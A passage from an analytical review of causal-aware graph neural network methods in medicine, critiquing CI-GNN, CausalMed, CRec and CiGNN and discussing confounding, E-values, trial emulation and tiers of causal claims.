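Zheng and colleagues also examine which connections CI-GNN selects. For depression, three other explanation methods highlighted many connections in the cerebellum, while CI-GNN selected few. They conclude that the other methods had picked up spurious correlations, because the cerebellum controls movement and its involvement in depression is "incompatible with our common sense". But many neuroscientists think the cerebellum also contributes to emotion and thought. For autism, CI-GNN itself selected links between the cerebellum and the visual network that no earlier study had reported, and Zheng and colleagues described this as a possible discovery. Agreement with expectations can't count as evidence for a method if disagreement also counts in its favour.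 An experiment could properly test the method by stimulating the selected connections and measuring patients' symptoms.

### Drug recommendation on intensive-care records

Mesinovic and colleagues give an example of how drug recommendation models can mistake co-occurrence for cause. Proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, may appear to protect the heart because doctors often prescribe them alongside aspirin. Several causal-aware recommenders are meant to avoid such mistakes.

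*CausalMed* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public collections of patient records from the same Boston hospital. After filtering, the smaller has 6,350 patients and the larger 60,125. For each hospital visit, the model takes the patient's current diagnoses and procedures, plus the drugs from the previous visit, and outputs a list of drugs.

CausalMed tries to find out which disease each drug is for. If two diseases often occur together and only one of them calls for a certain drug, a model based on co-occurrence will link the drug to both. CausalMed first uses GIES, one of the algorithms tested in CausalBench, to search for a causal graph of diseases, procedures and drugs that fits the records. It then estimates the effect of each disease on each drug, using a regression that adjusts for the confounders in this graph. Finally, a GNN combines the results with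 the patient's history.

In Li and colleagues' regression, the disease is the treatment variable and the drug is the outcome, so the regression estimates how much a disease changes the chance that a doctor prescribes the drug. This is a reasonable causal question about doctors' prescribing, but the paper describes the result as the effect of medications on diseases, which the regression does not estimate.

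The main score has the same limitation. For each visit, it compares the recommended drugs with those that the doctors prescribed:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{\text{drugs on both lists}}{\text{drugs on either list}}$$

If the doctor prescribed aspirin, an acid reducer and a statin, and the model recommends aspirin, an acid reducer and insulin, the two lists share two of their four distinct drugs, so the score is 0.5.

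| Method | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.492 | 0.457 |
| COGNet, the best competitor | 0.531 | 0.478 |
| CausalMed without its two causal parts | 0.534 | 0.485 |
| CausalMed | 0.539 | 0.490 |

The causal parts add 0.005 on each data set, and CausalMed would have been ahead without them. Li and colleagues also claim that CausalMed is safer than earlier systems. They measure safety by the share of recommended drug pairs with a known interaction, and the earlier system SafeDrug had a lower share on both data sets (6.6% against 7.1%, and 6.0% against 6.8%).

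A larger gain would still not show that CausalMed had corrected for prescribing habits, because a model scores higher when it reproduces them. Suppose doctors give the acid drug to 80 of 100 aspirin users, mostly out of habit, and only 40 of the 80 benefit. A model that recommends the drug to all 100 agrees with the doctors in 80 cases. A model that recommends it only to the 40 who benefit is better but scores lower, because it agrees with the doctors in 60 cases (those 40 and the 20 who weren't given the drug).

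Li and colleagues found that when two patients' records were 80% to 90% similar, their prescriptions were on average only 48.8% similar. They take this as a sign that treatment must be tailored to the patient. Some of the differences probably do reflect patients' needs, but some may reflect which doctor was on duty, and a model scored on agreement with doctors' prescriptions has to predict both.

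*Revisiting drug recommendation from a causal perspective* introduces CRec, which works on the drugs instead of the diseases. It divides each molecule's representation into a causal and a spurious part, depending on the patient's condition, then tries to remove the influence of the spurious part. According to Mesinovic and colleagues, CRec recommended drugs more accurately on both MIMIC data sets than methods that divide molecules by fixed rules. If accuracy here also means agreement with prescriptions, the same objection applies.

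Dividing the molecule also seems unlikely to solve the aspirin problem. The acid drug looks good because patients take a second drug with it, and that information isn't in the acid drug's structure. A method that used data on which drugs a patient takes together would have a better chance.

*Debiased, Longitudinal and Coordinated Drug Recommendation through Multi-Visit Clinic Records* (2022) presents DrugRec, an earlier recommender that does address the prescribing process. DrugRec uses front-door adjustment, which can estimate an effect despite a hidden confounder if the whole effect passes through a recorded intermediate step that the confounder doesn't directly influence. This approach assumes that prescribing in hospitals includes such a step, and a better score on MIMIC can't confirm that assumption.

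To learn what drugs do, a recommender would have to predict outcomes such as survival or kidney function. Mesinovic and colleagues describe an imagined consultation in which a system estimates heart risk and kidney function under each of three blood-pressure drugs. They name CRec as an example method for one step. But the figures are invented, and a model trained only to match prescriptions could not produce such estimates.

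### Blood pressure from wearable sensors

CiGNN, which is unrelated to CI-GNN despite the similar name, estimates blood pressure without a cuff, using a wearable heart monitor and an optical pulse sensor. As Mesinovic and colleagues describe it, the method starts from 222 features of the two signals. An algorithm called fast causal inference looks for features causally linked to blood pressure, and a neural method determines the direction of the links that the algorithm leaves undirected. A GNN then runs on the resulting graph and tracks changes from one heartbeat to the next.

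CiGNN reportedly outperformed other methods in people with normal and with high blood pressure, and stayed accurate in experiments that briefly changed people's blood pressure. The experiments are the most interesting part because a model could do well at rest by identifying what kind of person is wearing the sensor and predicting their usual blood pressure, much as the binding models in an earlier section recognised familiar molecules. Such a model would fail when the same person's pressure suddenly rose. CiGNN's accuracy in these experiments suggests that its features follow the pressure itself.

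The features can predict blood pressure without causing it. The shape of the pulse wave is partly an effect of blood pressure, and an effect can be an excellent way to measure its cause, as a thermometer reading is for fever. Nastl and Hardt similarly found, on tabular data, that adding effects of the outcome to the inputs improved predictions in new places. A stable relation is enough for estimating blood pressure, whichever way the causation runs, but the direction matters to anyone trying to lower blood pressure by changing one of the features. Mesinovic and colleagues note that the physiological mechanisms behind the selected features remain unknown.

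### Confounders that nobody recorded

All of these methods can adjust only for what the records contain. Records often don't explain why a doctor chose one drug over another, and the choice may depend on how frail a patient looked or what the patient preferred. GIES, the algorithm in CausalMed, assumes that no such hidden common causes exist. Fast causal inference allows for them but leaves more arrows undecided.

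The way patients get into the records can also mislead a model. Mesinovic and colleagues describe an intensive-care study by Plecko and colleagues that compared Indigenous with other patients in Australia, and African-American with White patients in the United States. Some causal paths, such as worse chronic health on arrival, raised minority patients' risk of death. But with all the recorded variables held equal, minority patients survived more often. The suggested explanation is that people with poor access to a family doctor end up in intensive care with less severe, preventable conditions. A model trained on such records could learn that belonging to a minority protects a patient, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma does.

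Sensitivity analysis doesn't remove hidden confounding, but it can show how strong the confounding would have to be to explain a result. A common version is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

In the first invented hospital, 13% of patients without the acid drug had heart attacks and 7% of those with it, a ratio of 1.86. The E-value is 1.86 + √(1.86 × 0.86), or about 3.1. If a hidden factor is to explain the whole difference, it can do so by making heart attacks 3.1 times as likely and being 3.1 times as common among patients without the acid drug. If one of these ratios is smaller, the other has to be larger. In general, a factor with ratios a and b can create an apparent risk ratio of at most

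$$\frac{ab}{a + b - 1}$$

Going without aspirin triples the risk of a heart attack (15% against 5%) and is four times as common among patients who don't take the acid drug (80% against 20%). The formula gives 12/6 = 2, which is more than 1.86, so aspirin use can account for the entire difference.

The example also shows that a high E-value can falsely reassure people. An analyst who had no data on aspirin might think that a hidden factor this strong was unlikely and recommend the acid drug. Mesinovic and colleagues call an E-value of 1.8 moderately robust in an illustration of their own, yet here an effect that doesn't exist has an E-value of 3.1. Interpreting the E-value depends on whether somebody who knows the hospital can think of a factor that strong, and here a pharmacist would probably think of aspirin quickly.

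### Checks that would carry weight

Testing a model at other hospitals is the easiest check. It can reveal shortcuts like the one in the X-rays, where the model depends on something peculiar to its training hospitals. Testing CausalMed on both MIMIC collections isn't such a check, because they come from the same hospital. Even testing at other hospitals misses shortcuts based on practices that all the hospitals share, such as treating asthma patients aggressively.

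Natural experiments can get around shared habits. Suppose a hospital starts giving the acid drug to every new patient on 1 March. Patients admitted in February and March should be much alike except for the drug, so comparing their heart attack rates comes close to a trial. If a model trained on the older records predicts a large drop in heart attacks and none follows, it has mistaken an association for an effect.

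Researchers can also compare estimates from patient records with the results of completed trials. In trial emulation, they write down a trial's protocol, including who could take part, which treatments it compared and when follow-up began, and then select the patients in the records who fit. The RCT-DUPLICATE project, which published its results in JAMA in 2023, did this for 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. The correlation between its estimates and the trial results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 for the 16 trials it could emulate closely, and 0.53 for the other 16.

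The project used conventional statistical adjustment and no GNN. Its results suggest that records can support causal conclusions when the question and the data match a trial that could be run, and that they are much less reliable when they don't. A causal-aware graph method could be tested the same way if it estimated drug effects, which CausalMed doesn't. Passing the test for drugs that already have a trial would be encouraging but not conclusive for drugs that have none, since doctors may prescribe those for other reasons.

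The strongest check is a prospective trial of the model. A trial of a drug recommender could randomly assign wards to work with or without it and compare how the patients fare. Testing whether the causal part helps would require a third group of wards that use the recommender with that part removed. Both Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested their models only on existing data, which is normal for a new method but leaves the effect on patients unknown.

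Mesinovic and colleagues suggest combining the different kinds of evidence into a single score. Each kind gets +1 if it supports the causal claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it is unclear. They illustrate this with partly hypothetical findings on whether deposits of the protein amyloid cause mental decline in Alzheimer's disease.

| Evidence | Weight | Result in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
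| Biological plausibility | 0.20 | +1 |
| Replication in other groups of patients | 0.25 | +1 |
| Natural experiments | 0.30 | −1 |
| Prospective trials | 0.15 | −1 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.10 | 0 |

The total is exactly zero, and they conclude that predictions based on the claim deserve caution. That conclusion is sensible, but the scoring gives too little weight to prospective trials, which count for less than biological plausibility. If several large trials contradicted a claim and everything else supported it, the score would still be 0.70, even though most doctors would stop using the treatment.

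### Three tiers of causal claim

The more useful proposal from Mesinovic and colleagues is to sort methods into three tiers, based on what researchers claim for them and what the methods can show.

- Tier 1, causally-inspired: the design borrows causal ideas, such as looking for features that are stable across environments, but makes no claim that the learned relations are causal.
- Tier 2, causally-structured: the method learns a causal graph or estimates an effect under stated assumptions, and the results agree with what is already known.
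- Tier 3, causally-validated: the method claims a new causal relation. The claim needs a plausible mechanism, replication in at least two independent groups of patients, support from experiments or prospective intervention studies, and a sensitivity analysis.

They rate whole classes of methods and place the classes that include CI-GNN, CiGNN and PDGrapher at "Tier 1–2". No class reaches Tier 3. CausalMed and CRec are missing from that table, but one can apply the tier definitions to them and try to place the other three methods more exactly.

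| Model | What its designers say it finds | Evidence | Tier on that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI-GNN | Brain connections causally related to a diagnosis | Accuracy, including at left-out sites; partial agreement with earlier brain studies | 1 |
| CiGNN | Signal features causally linked to blood pressure | Accuracy in several groups and during induced changes | 2 at most |
| CausalMed | Which disease each drug treats | Agreement with prescriptions; one patient's visit in detail | 2 at most, for a claim about prescribing |
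| CRec | The causal part of a drug molecule | Reported accuracy on MIMIC | 1 |

The tiers have no place for a method like CI-GNN, for which Zheng and colleagues claim more than their evidence supports. Its objective measures association, which suggests Tier 1, but Tier 1 is meant for methods presented without causal claims, and they make causal claims for CI-GNN.

This is the causal-washing that Mesinovic and colleagues warn about, and it takes several forms. Some researchers use words such as "causal representation" for methods that never estimate the effect of an intervention, others support a causal claim only with predictive accuracy, and others don't state the assumptions their claim depends on. Mesinovic and colleagues don't accuse any particular model, but CI-GNN comes close to the first form as they describe it. They say that neither CI-GNN nor DisC delivers causal inference in the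 formal sense, yet elsewhere they call CI-GNN's analysis of brain connections "causally grounded". Busy clinicians are likely to make the same slip, since even the reviewers who warned against it did.

Explanation methods add to the confusion because "cause" can refer to what drives the model's prediction or what drives the disease. Mesinovic and colleagues describe a study by Behnam and colleagues, who applied such a method to a GNN that predicts whether mild memory problems will progress to dementia. The method selected high blood pressure, stroke and sex, among other variables, as causal drivers of the predictions. This may be true of the predictions without being true of the disease. In the first invented hospital, changing a patient's entry from "no acid drug" to "acid drug" causes the model to lower its prediction from 13% to 7%, even though the drug has no effect on the patient's heart.

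Mesinovic and colleagues want reporting guidelines, like those for trials and observational studies, to make such claims easier to judge. Authors would have to draw the causal graph they assume, name the exact effect they estimate, add a sensitivity analysis, and distinguish causal findings from associations. For CausalMed, naming the effect would have been enough to make clear that the effect concerns prescribing.

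Regulators reportedly don't yet require makers of medical software to validate its causal claims. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guidance on evidence from routine medical data and on the credibility of computer models used in device applications. But its approach to software that learns from data focuses on predictive performance and safety monitoring, and doesn't cover how to validate a causal or counterfactual claim drawn from observational records. The rules for drugs are much stricter. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to show that it works in adequate and well-controlled studies, and a correlation in hospital records would not normally be enough. A program that recommended an acid-reducing drug to protect the heart would also imply that the drug has this effect, but a test of the program's predictive accuracy could leave that claim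 unexamined.
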